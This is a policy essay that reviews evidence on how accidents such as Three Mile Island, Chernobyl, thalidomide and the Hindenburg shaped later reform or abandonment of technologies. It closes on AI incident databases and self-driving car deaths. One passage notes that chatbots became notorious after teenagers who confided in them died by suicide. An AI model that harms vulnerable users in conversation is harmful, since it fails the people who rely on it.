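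Costs also rose in France, West Germany and Britain without a comparable accident, which counts against Three Mile Island as the main cause. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares nuclear and coal plants in the same American states, and finds that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Expensive labour or credit would have raised the cost of both. The result suggests that local opposition made reactors more expensive. Many environmentalists of the 1970s preferred coal, which would explain why coal plants were not affected. But opposition was growing well before 1979, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the accident.

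### Studies that compare countries

Reactor construction fell by 72 percent worldwide after Three Mile Island, according to a frequently quoted figure. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it to warn that one disaster could do the same to AI. The figure probably comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) describes a database he compiled, covering every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000 and nearly 75 accidents. He published the statistical analysis as *Splitting Atoms* (2012).

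Two other studies follow many countries over time: *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) and *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Poberejsky and Gex focus on the United States.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 129 countries, 1965–2000 | Periods before and after major accidents | Countries much less likely to start a reactor after an accident, especially democracies and newcomers |
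| Csereklyei | 31 countries, 1965–2009 | Periods before and after three accidents, allowing for energy use | No worldwide effect from Three Mile Island; a negative one from Chernobyl, which faded in some regions after 10 to 30 years |
| Poberejsky and Gex | Reactors and patents by country | A weighted mix of countries that kept building | About 200 American reactors missing by 2020 |
| Makarin and colleagues | 34 countries that built reactors | Years before and after Chernobyl | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer additional reactors per country per year |

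Fuhrmann's model estimates the chance that a country starts building a reactor, but CNAS reported the result as a fall in the amount of construction. In the model, a country that cut its programme from ten new reactors to one would count as unchanged. The larger weakness is that other things also changed between the years before an accident and the years after it. World construction starts had peaked at 44 in 1976, according to BMK, the Austrian climate ministry, so a simple comparison of periods can attribute to Three Mile Island a decline that had already begun.

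Fuhrmann and Csereklyei disagree about Three Mile Island, but both could be right. Most of Fuhrmann's 129 countries never built a reactor, and he found the strongest effects among states that had not already invested in nuclear power. The accident may have deterred newcomers while established builders continued building. Csereklyei's measure also responds slowly because she counted capacity under construction, which includes each reactor until it is finished. She found no significant effect from interest rates, which Koomey and Hultman consider important.

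### Two hundred missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex used synthetic control, which weights countries that did not experience an event so that their average follows the affected country's record as closely as possible before the event. The weighted average afterwards is an estimate of what would have happened without the event. In 1980 the United States had 119 reactors by their count, and the synthetic United States had 116. In 2020 the United States had 96 and the synthetic United States had 284.

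The method's reliability depends on which countries are in the comparison. Poberejsky and Gex argued that Belgium, Spain and Sweden would contaminate it because they also cut back, whereas France, Japan and the Soviet Union would be suitable because they had kept building. Excluding countries that stopped assumes that the accident made them stop. It also makes a large gap almost inevitable, since the United States is then compared only with countries that continued.

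The synthetic version also matches the United States poorly in places before the accident, with 49 reactors in 1970 against the actual 78. Construction in the synthetic version then continues through the 1980s at a pace that American utilities had already abandoned in 1975. Poberejsky and Gex reply that 94 American reactors were at some stage of construction in 1979, so demand had not suddenly vanished. However, utilities had ordered most of these during the boom, and 42 of the 94 were never finished. Two hundred is therefore better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

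Poberejsky and Gex's second claim is that the accident stifled innovation. Patents for "obtaining energy" from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year worldwide to about 30 in 1980, while other nuclear patents showed no such break. They estimate that the accident prevented 350 patents and that new reactors would otherwise be about three times as powerful today. But that patent category mostly covers things like batteries powered by radioactive material. Nuclear reactors have a separate category, and the researchers' own analysis found no clear relation between patents in that category and reactor size. The claim about more powerful reactors should therefore probably be set aside.

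### Chernobyl in democracies and elsewhere

Makarin and colleagues classed 15 of their 34 countries as democracies, using scores from 1985. After Chernobyl, yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per democracy, depending on the adjustments, and by at most 0.3 per country elsewhere. They attribute the difference to the influence of fossil fuel companies and miners' unions on elected politicians. Fuhrmann also found a larger effect in democracies.

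The main weakness is timing. A reactor takes about seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation, so the reactors that opened in the late 1980s reflected decisions from the 1970s. Every American reactor that opened in those years had been ordered by 1973. A drop in openings after April 1986 therefore cannot be the result of utilities ordering fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. A related paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies, which fits the dates better.

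The contrast may have other causes. Democracies had most of the world's reactors in 1985, so they had more growth to lose. Most were also rich countries where electricity demand was no longer growing fast. The World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* lists 70 reactors now under construction, with almost half of the capacity in China. The study classes South Korea as a non-democracy because of its 1985 score, but the country became a democracy within three years and kept building reactors.

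### Deaths from the coal burned instead

If accidents stopped utilities from building reactors, some of the replacement electricity came from coal, whose smoke kills people. Poberejsky and Gex estimated the American toll between 1979 and 2020 at about 1.2 million premature deaths, or 2.3 million assuming reactors would also have become more powerful. They assumed about 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a rate they derived from a government estimate. Carbon dioxide is only a proxy, because soot and sulphur cause the deaths, and the amounts released with each tonne vary with the coal and the equipment. A European study they also cite implies about 25 deaths per million tonnes from coal, which would cut the lower estimate to roughly 750,000.

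Makarin and colleagues found from satellite images that the haze over cities thinned after a nuclear plant opened nearby. They converted this into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant and multiplied it by 389, which they treated as the number of missing plants. This gave 318 million life-years lost worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking the figures literally. The multiplication is also flawed because it applies the benefit of a whole plant to each of 389 reactors, and American plants have 1.7 reactors on average.

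The two American estimates differ widely. If each premature death shortens a life by ten years, 141 million life-years is about 14 million deaths, six to twelve times what Poberejsky and Gex calculated for a similar number of missing reactors. The larger total is about 370,000 deaths a year, more than most estimates for all American air pollution. Neither total is reliable, but reactors that replaced coal plants would surely have saved many lives.

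Estimates for Fukushima are firmer because the reactors already existed and would otherwise have kept running. Japan suspended operation at all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the 2011 accident and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, whom Poberejsky and Gex cite, attribute about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. By comparison, Japan's Reconstruction Agency linked 2,313 deaths among evacuees to the disaster but not to radiation, and UN scientists have documented no harm to residents' health from the radiation itself. In Germany, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that closing half of the country's reactors cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, largely through dirtier air. These harms came from the governments' responses, and neither government had to close undamaged reactors that quickly.

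### New medicines after 1962

In a 1973 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 amendments to American drug law. Companies had introduced about 40 drugs with a new active ingredient each year in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs from the recent size of the market, then used it to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments. It predicted roughly as many as before, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments. He estimated that consumers lost as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have cost them.

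His comparison group is a forecast, and new drugs had already become less frequent after about 1959. The law also followed the thalidomide scandal within a year, so data from one country cannot separate their effects. Companies that had seen Grünenthal's disaster would have tested more carefully whatever the law required, and doctors would have been slower to prescribe new drugs.

In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a better comparison, between the United States and Britain. Thalidomide had frightened companies in both countries, and any shortage of easy discoveries would have affected both, but only American companies faced the American law at home. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. These figures suggest that the law roughly doubled the cost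 of a new drug, while factors common to both countries roughly tripled it. Because Britain had started its own voluntary safety reviews in 1964, the comparison measures only how much more the American rules cost than the British ones.

Peltzman also argued that the law had saved patients little, because even without it doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that did not work. The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 makes this harder to believe, since by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's defenders can answer that many of these had small sales. The agency's defenders likewise said that many of the drugs never introduced after the law would have been minor variations on old ones. Counting new ingredients gives a copy of an existing sedative the same weight as a cure, so the fall in numbers is weak evidence about patients' health.

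### Learning from accidents

According to Poberejsky and Gex, American reactors produced about 60 percent of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90 percent by 2000. Most of this improvement came too late to be a simple effect of the reforms after Three Mile Island, which the industry's supporters often credit. In the late 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets, and Davis and Wolfram found that this made reactors more efficient. They could compare plants that changed owners with plants that did not, but the post-accident rules don't allow a similar comparison because they applied to every reactor at once.

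Unplanned shutdowns are a closer measure of what the reforms were meant to achieve. *Learning by Accident?* (Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1996) followed individual plants and found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island. Allowing for each plant's age and design rules out some other explanations for the fall, but it cannot rule out other changes across the industry in 1979.

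Airlines provide more cases, since there are many of them and they have accidents at different times. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents than those whose earlier ones had similar causes. This difference appeared mainly among specialised carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that managers tend to settle on a simple answer such as pilot error after a run of similar events, but search more widely after a mixture. Of the accident statistics, these are the most relevant to the Lion Air dispute. However, the researchers worked from the recorded causes of accidents and did not observe what managers said to each other.

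Flying has become much safer since the 1970s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that passengers faced a risk of death of 1 in 13.7 million per boarding from 2018 to 2022, compared with 1 in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Lessons from accident investigations surely contributed, but so did better engines, radar and forecasting. No group of airlines went without these changes, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

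### Passengers after a crash

On 25 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The FAA grounded the type for 37 days. Barnett and Anthony LoFaso later studied routes where travellers could choose between DC-10s and other aircraft, and found little sign that passengers avoided the DC-10 for long. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, Barnett and two colleagues used data from travel agents and found that bookings on the type fell by about a third at first but mostly recovered within about two months.

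This comparison is convincing because the flights were similar in most respects except the aircraft. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal accident cost a US airline's shareholders about 1 percent of the company's value on average, and that the airline's passenger numbers fell only slightly. Such effects are hard to measure for the 737 MAX because it returned to service in late 2020, when the pandemic had emptied most flights.

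### Which estimates hold up

The booking studies and the American–British drug comparison are the most trustworthy, because each compares an affected group with a similar unaffected one. Chernobyl's fallout allows another such comparison, because rain brought down far more of it in some parts of Sweden than in others. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that people in the more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after controlling for earlier views on nuclear power. It is well established that the Three Mile Island accident directly harmed its owner's other projects, and it probably affected other half-built reactors too. Its long-run effect on the American fleet could be almost anywhere from a handful of reactors to 200.

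None of these studies measures the effect of framing on what utilities built, what companies invented or how people travelled. An estimate for Chernobyl combines the effects of the fallout, the news coverage, the campaigners and the regulators' response. The American drug estimate measures the effect of the 1962 law as a whole, without separating out how much Mintz's story contributed to its passage.

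Makarin and colleagues come closest to testing whether framing affected what happened to a technology. They used a language model to sort articles from leading newspapers in each American state by their attitude to nuclear energy. After Chernobyl, newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than other newspapers, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident than their colleagues. The increase began only in 1987, as a general election approached, so the election may have mattered as much as the accident. Both findings are good evidence that people with an interest in coal or oil promoted a frame that suited them, but the researchers did not test whether the articles and speeches stopped any reactors.

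## Comparing many accidents: what separated reform from abandonment

Several things could explain why American utilities gave up ordering reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island frightened people, the company that ran the plant had falsified safety tests, and the industry was short of customers and had organised opponents. To tell which of these mattered, researchers have to compare Three Mile Island with accidents that had some of these features but not others.

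### What the theories predict

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why governments take up some problems and ignore others. As a post about disasters in the AI policy newsletter The Option Space explains, he concluded that policy changes when, at the same time, people can no longer ignore a problem, experts have already worked out a feasible solution, and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called this a policy window. It usually closes without result unless somebody is ready to present the solution as the answer to the problem, as Senator Kefauver's staff did with the story of Frances Kelsey. If Kingdon is right, an accident should lead to legislation quickly where a proposal already exists, and slowly or never where none does.

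Kingdon also found that crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy. According to *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl 2005), a student's review of this literature, part of Kingdon's explanation was that the public seldom thinks about transport, so it takes a crash to put the subject on the agenda, and that a crash concentrates the harm in one place.

Thomas Birkland, who defined the focusing event, argued that a disaster's effect depends on who is ready to use it. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy towns, but political responses to them differed. Earthquake experts had formed a cohesive coalition that pressed for precautions against the next earthquake. No coalition that strong had formed around hurricanes, and debate after a storm was mostly about relief money.

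Oil spills had the clearest effect on legislation. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and public anger ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers. Birkland thought Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were invisible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. The NRC changed its rules so much after the accident that Mowl's stronger claim, that it had no real effect on policy, can hardly be right. Birkland focused on Congress, but the reforms after 1979 came mostly from the NRC and the utilities' own inspectorate.

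Focusing events tend to help people who want change, because more attention to a subject usually brings more criticism of existing policy, and a sudden event gives those in charge little time to prepare a flattering account. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) added that groups on both sides then work to widen the issue or contain it. On this theory, two similar accidents should have different effects if organised campaigners existed before only one of them.

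Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on what people thought of an industry before anything went wrong. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes their idea of a policy monopoly, in which a few officials and interest groups control a subject because everyone else accepts their account of it or finds the subject too dull or technical to bother with. Critics who cannot get a hearing turn to another institution, such as a court or a different committee. If a new image of the subject catches on there, many outsiders get involved and the monopoly can collapse. An accident should therefore do little damage to a technology with a good reputation and a lot to one whose reputation is already failing.

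*Agendas and Instability* uses nuclear power as its main example of such a collapse. Baumgartner and Jones also found that policy monopolies in tobacco, pesticides, airlines, trucking and telecommunications broke up or changed radically. The US Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, largely because critics had attacked high prices, so a monopoly can collapse without an accident. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper, applied the theory to fifty years of British nuclear power and found some support for it and some weaknesses.

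### Why aviation learns from its crashes

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly linked, that small failures will occasionally combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding safety devices can make this worse, because the devices also interact. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power on these grounds, but he thought airlines were worth keeping and improving.

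*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) attributes the difference to how engineers establish that a machine is safe. Regulators commonly require a critical aircraft system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. To show this, one test system would have to run faultlessly for more than 114,000 years, so engineers test individual parts and multiply. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, both should fail 1 time in 100 million if the failures are unrelated. But a flock of birds can hit both engines, and at Fukushima a single tsunami disabled backup generators that engineers had counted as independent.

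This arithmetic should be unreliable, yet airliners are about as safe as the calculations indicate. Downer argues that this is because aviation regulators depend much more on the record of earlier aircraft than on such calculations. The fleet flies an enormous number of hours, and investigators learn detailed lessons from each crash. Those lessons still apply to later aircraft because manufacturers change the basic design slowly. By Downer's count, Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights in the 27 years when Concorde was in service, while Concorde made about 50,000. One fatal accident in 50,000 flights made Concorde at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, although people remember it as safe.

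Reactors resemble Concorde more than they resemble the 737. About 400 were operating in 2011, of several basic types and generations, and builders had adapted each one to its site. They have not run for enough years to confirm the very low accident rates that regulators promise. Downer cites estimates of roughly one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted.

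The variety of designs also gives insiders a ready defence. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly explained that those reactors were unlike the ones elsewhere. Downer points out that if an accident at one plant is not evidence about the safety of others, then neither are years without an accident at that plant.

Downer's theory explains the MAX crashes well, although he published it before they happened. Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which let a new function benefit from the reputation of an old aircraft. The theory explains nuclear power after 1979 less well. Downer accepts that the industry learns some general lessons, but one of them, training operators to recognise a loss of coolant, applies to almost every reactor. He also explains only whether engineers can make a technology safer. Whether people then keep using it depends on other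 things, and airlines retired Concorde in 2003 despite its redesign after the Paris crash.

### How researchers chose their cases

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book, compares regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they picked cases in which regulation typically did change, because they wanted to know how it changes. They also name crises that led to little regulatory change, such as US mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina, and a reform that followed no crisis, the 1990 US acid rain programme. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, had earlier written that crises "sometimes" spur regulation.

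The editors were frank about this choice, but it limits what the book can show about causes. Suppose that 20 of 100 accidents lead to new laws, and that newspapers identified a villain in 16 of those 20 and in 64 of the other 80. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so villains made no difference. A researcher who studied only the 20 accidents that led to laws could mistake the 16 villains for strong evidence that villains matter.

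The same caution applies to *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), which lists factors that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. They include blocked proposals that the government had already invested in, severe harm with clear villains and victims, a sense that the crisis could happen to "us", an effective narrative, and repeated crises. All are plausible, but the slides do not show how often these factors were present when no reform followed. Balleisen also noted that reform often takes a decade or more, so a researcher who looks too early will mistake slow reform for no reform.

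Studying famous accidents biases the sample in another way. In *Catastrophe and Control* (1994), Roush studied the New York blackouts of 1965 and 1977, Three Mile Island, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and Chernobyl. He chose disasters that "everybody knows about" and concluded that they had taught citizens how large technological systems work and emboldened them to challenge experts. His evidence is good for Bhopal, after which American campaigners won a legal right to know which chemicals local factories held. But his selection excluded disasters that few people had heard of, such as the 1966 fuel melt at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, and the public could not have learned from those. Fame is itself partly a result of framing, so a sample of famous accidents will tend to exaggerate how much framing matters.

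Writers on AI policy have also collected historical cases, and many look to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) instead uses tobacco, oil and the early internet to argue for acting early, but warns that no two situations are entirely parallel. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates the harm of a dozen events alongside the policies that followed. It acknowledges that some entries were checked less thoroughly than others. It also covers only events that activists had used to argue for new policies, so it leaves out those that activists ignored or never noticed.

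The Option Space has the best method of these collections for studying when a disaster leads to an international agreement, because its four cases differ in outcome. Three Mile Island led to no agreement, Chernobyl to two binding conventions within five months, the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and COVID-19 to a weak treaty in 2025. The post attributes the successes to five conditions, including clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders and an existing institution that countries trust. Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions mattered, as the post more or less concedes by calling itself a rough map. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which drafted the Chernobyl conventions, still existed in 2011, but Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan, so a trusted institution is evidently not enough to produce a binding agreement.

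### Three more accidents

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. Thirty-five of the 97 people aboard died, along with a man on the ground. American and German investigators thought that static electricity had probably ignited leaking hydrogen. The obvious remedy was helium, which does not burn and which the ship's designers had originally wanted. The United States produced almost all the world's helium and restricted its export. Congress relaxed the restriction after the fire, but the Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to supply Nazi Germany. The Germans finished a sister ship but never carried paying passengers on it, and they scrapped it in 1940.

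The Hindenburg fire probably did not end the airship, although its vivid radio and newsreel coverage is why people often say it did. Britain had already given up large airships after the R101 crashed in France in 1930, killing 48 people, and the US Navy had lost interest after it lost the *Akron* and the *Macon* at sea in 1933 and 1935. Nobody filmed those crashes, and the two American ships were filled with helium, which does not burn. Airships were expensive, few and vulnerable to storms, and in 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in about a day, compared with two or three days by airship.

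On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, discovered that one of two reactors making plutonium for bombs was on fire. They put it out with water the next day. Radioactive iodine had escaped, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Nobody died at the time, but a study fifty years later estimated that the release might have caused around 240 cancers. The release was much larger than the one at Three Mile Island.

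The public reaction was small. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept the inquiry's full report secret and published a shortened account because he was negotiating with Washington over sharing nuclear weapons technology. The government released the original in 1988. Britain abandoned both Windscale reactors, one damaged and the other of doubtful safety, and in 1959 passed a law to license and inspect commercial reactors. It opened nine more nuclear power stations between 1962 and 1971. Officials could argue that the fire had no bearing on the power stations, because these circulated carbon dioxide in a closed loop, while Windscale's reactors blew air over the fuel and out of a chimney. British campaigners were organising at this time, but mostly against nuclear weapons, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began four months after the fire.

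Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a mild form of an inherited liver disease. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which doctors used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later. His father at first defended the doctors but changed his mind that December, as he learned that monkeys had died in related experiments, that the researchers had been slow to report side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the institute's director had a financial stake in a gene therapy company.

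The FDA suspended the institute's trials in January 2000. Investors and researchers retreated from the field, especially from 2002, when several children in a French trial developed leukaemia. Some scientists, including James Wilson, the director at Pennsylvania, kept working on gentler viruses. In December 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death, the FDA approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. It is hard to say how much of the delay Gelsinger's death caused, because the leukaemia cases would have set the field back anyway and the early viruses did not work well.

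### Eight possible explanations

The table lists the four main accidents and these three, along with the factors that might explain what followed. The outcome is for the whole technology, so the entry for thalidomide refers to new medicines in general.

| | New medicines (thalidomide) | Jet airliners (Comet) | Airliners (737 MAX) | British reactors (Windscale) | Gene therapy (Gelsinger) | US reactors (Three Mile Island) | Airships (*Hindenburg*) |
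|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Reform | Reform | Reform | Reform | Abandonment of many programmes, then reform | Reform of working plants, abandonment of planned ones | Abandonment |
| Deaths | Thousands | 99 | 346 | None at the time | 1 | None at the time | 36 |
| Cause that engineers or doctors could fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by using another design | Partly, after years | Yes | Yes, with helium |
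| Good substitute | No | Slower aircraft | Few | Coal, which officials expected to run short | None for many patients | Coal | Ships, then aeroplanes |
| Organised opponents | No | No | No | Few | Few | Many | No |
| Economic health beforehand | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, on state money | Promising, with no products | Weak | Weak, on state money |
| Trusted investigator | Varied by country | Yes | Partly | No, secret report | Partly | Yes | Yes |
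| Bill already drafted | Only in the US | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Could not happen here" | Seldom argued | Argued by Boeing, believed | Argued about foreign pilots, rejected | Argued, believed | Argued about other viruses, partly believed | Mostly dropped | Argued about helium, ignored |

The number of deaths does not explain why some accidents led to reform and others to abandonment. Thalidomide and the MAX were the deadliest cases, and both technologies survived. AI Impacts' ratings show a similar pattern. COVID-19, which some people attribute to a laboratory leak, killed millions and produced no significant change in the rules for virus research. Dolly the cloned sheep harmed nobody in 1997, yet AI Impacts credits her with helping to turn Europeans against genetically modified food. This is doubtful, because AI Impacts lists exactly the same result for mad cow disease. Repetition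 seems to matter more than the number of deaths, since regulators grounded the Comet and the MAX only after another crash.

Nearly all of these accidents had a fixable cause, so that also does not explain why some led to reform and others to abandonment. A fix does matter in the short run, since the Comet could not fly again until engineers understood why it had broken up, and gene therapists needed better viruses. But a fix is useful only if somebody can obtain it and will pay for it, and the Germans could not get helium for their airships.

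The seven cases give little support to the idea that a trusted investigator saves a technology. Kemeny's commission had as much public authority as Lord Cohen's inquiry into the Comet, and a stronger claim to independence than the Windscale inquiry, whose leader had run Britain's atomic bomb project. Investigators influenced what people changed and whom they blamed. Having a bill ready before the accident likewise affected the timing and content of the law. It explains why Congress acted within a year of thalidomide's withdrawal and why oil spill legislation passed so soon after 1989, much as Kingdon would have predicted. The MAX is a partial exception, because Congress passed its reform 21 months after the second crash without a bill ready beforehand. This suggests that a strong enough shock and a long investigation can also produce a law, but more slowly.

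Organised opposition explains the difference between Windscale and Three Mile Island better than any other political factor, and this is the best evidence for Birkland's theory and for Baumgartner and Jones's. Windscale released more radiation but had less effect, because few people in 1957 had a critical account of nuclear power with which to interpret the accident, and the government withheld much of the evidence. Organised opposition was not necessary for abandonment, however, since airships were abandoned although nobody campaigned against them.

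Claiming that an accident "could not happen here" is a risky defence. It worked for British power stations, and for Boeing in the 1950s, when the company could show customers how its 707 was built to survive a crack. It worked badly for Union Carbide. After Bhopal the company assured Americans that its plant in Institute, West Virginia, which made the same chemical, was safe. In August 1985 a toxic cloud from that plant sent about 135 people to hospital, and the following year Congress passed the right-to-know law. Blaming foreign pilots for the MAX crashes worked no better. In 2011, after Fukushima, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, reasoned that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not master the risk, Germany could no longer use this defence.

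The two economic factors best distinguish reform from abandonment across the seven cases. Utilities gave up planned reactors, and airlines gave up airships, when the technology was already struggling and something else could do its job. The factors overlap, since a technology with a cheaper rival is bound to struggle. Hindsight can also distort judgments about which technologies were already struggling. The *Hindenburg* had completed a busy season in 1936, and its owners planned more ships, so the airship's prospects looked better in April 1937 than they do now.

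Thalidomide is a clearer test of whether substitutes mattered, because the drug and its dangers stayed the same. Doctors had many other sedatives, but few treatments for the complication of leprosy for which the drug returned to use. The ozone treaty also suggests that substitutes mattered. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, and the industry fought regulation for a decade. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support regulation after developing replacements it could sell at a profit.

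German reactors are a counterexample to the claim that economic weakness precedes abandonment. They were profitable in 2011, and the government closed the last of them in 2023. Germany had the strongest anti-nuclear movement of any large country and could burn coal or build wind turbines instead. France had far fewer opponents in power and got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, which it could not replace quickly. Japan paid heavily to do without its reactors and has since reopened some. In most of these cases, people abandon a technology only if they have a tolerable substitute, and when they have one, either weak finances or strong opponents can be enough.

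### What is left for framing

Seven cases cannot properly test eight factors. Even if each factor were a yes or no, there would be 256 possible combinations, and a researcher could find a rule to fit any seven of them. The main support for the conclusion about substitutes is that it also fits cases outside the table.

If this comparison is roughly right, framing seldom decides whether a technology survives. Britain, the United States and Germany all gave up passenger or naval airships after accidents that differed greatly in how, and whether, the public saw them. Airlines kept buying jets both after a judge excused de Havilland and after legislators condemned Boeing. Framing matters more where the economic case is close, as it was for American reactors in the 1980s, and where a substitute exists but costs more, as in Germany. It also helps produce some of the other factors. Opponents organise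 partly by persuading people of their account, and Macmillan kept Windscale's opponents weak by withholding the evidence from them.

Accidents threaten companies more than technologies. Mowl describes a study by Birkland and Nath of how three American firms explained their own disasters. Exxon first blamed ice floes for the *Valdez* spill, then the ship's captain, while campaigners blamed the company for letting him command a tanker. Exxon lost the argument and a new law followed, but the company was too rich for the spill to threaten its survival. The airline ValuJet had cut corners on safety before one of its aircraft crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people. It had no convincing explanation and little money, and nobody in its industry defended it. Its name disappeared in a merger the next year. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box responded badly at first when its undercooked hamburgers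 poisoned hundreds of people in 1993. Customers came back after it recalled its meat, paid medical bills, raised its standards and shifted some of the blame to a supplier and weak federal guidelines.

Nobody proposed giving up oil tankers, airliners or hamburgers after any of these accidents. A good explanation may have saved Jack in the Box, but Exxon survived despite a bad one, so even for individual companies the explanation seems to matter most when survival is in doubt.

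## Deaths and injuries involving self-driving cars and chatbots

Uber and General Motors each gave up on driverless taxis after one of their cars hit a pedestrian. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept going and was running more than 4,000 cars by November 2026. Like tankers and airliners, driverless taxis have so far outlasted companies that had bad accidents with them. Chatbots, a newer technology, became notorious after several teenagers who had confided in them died by suicide. A death of that kind is much harder to attribute to a machine than a car crash is.

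### What the databases count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, damage or unauthorised access. The best-known list of these events is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year.

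Hoffmann warns that because the database depends on journalism, it over-represents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. Some entries describe one event, while others combine several that journalists reported as a single story. Slow harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely appear because they do not happen on a particular day. The total may rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it, or because more reporters cover it.

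Hoffmann checked a classification of AI harms against 200 random entries and concluded that harm has so far been only weakly connected to a system's capability. This fairly describes the entries, many of which involve narrow systems such as search rankings, but it is weak evidence about the most capable models, which had had little time to do damage.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a reporting system like those for medicines, such as the yellow cards that British doctors have used since the thalidomide disaster. Companies would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones. The compulsory part is narrow because a vague duty tends to produce either very few reports or many useless ones.

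Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, whether or not journalists hear of them. These reports need careful reading. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars stopped at a red light, killing a person in one of them. The crash counts as a fatal one involving a driverless car because an empty Waymo car was in the line.

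### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. An Uber operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

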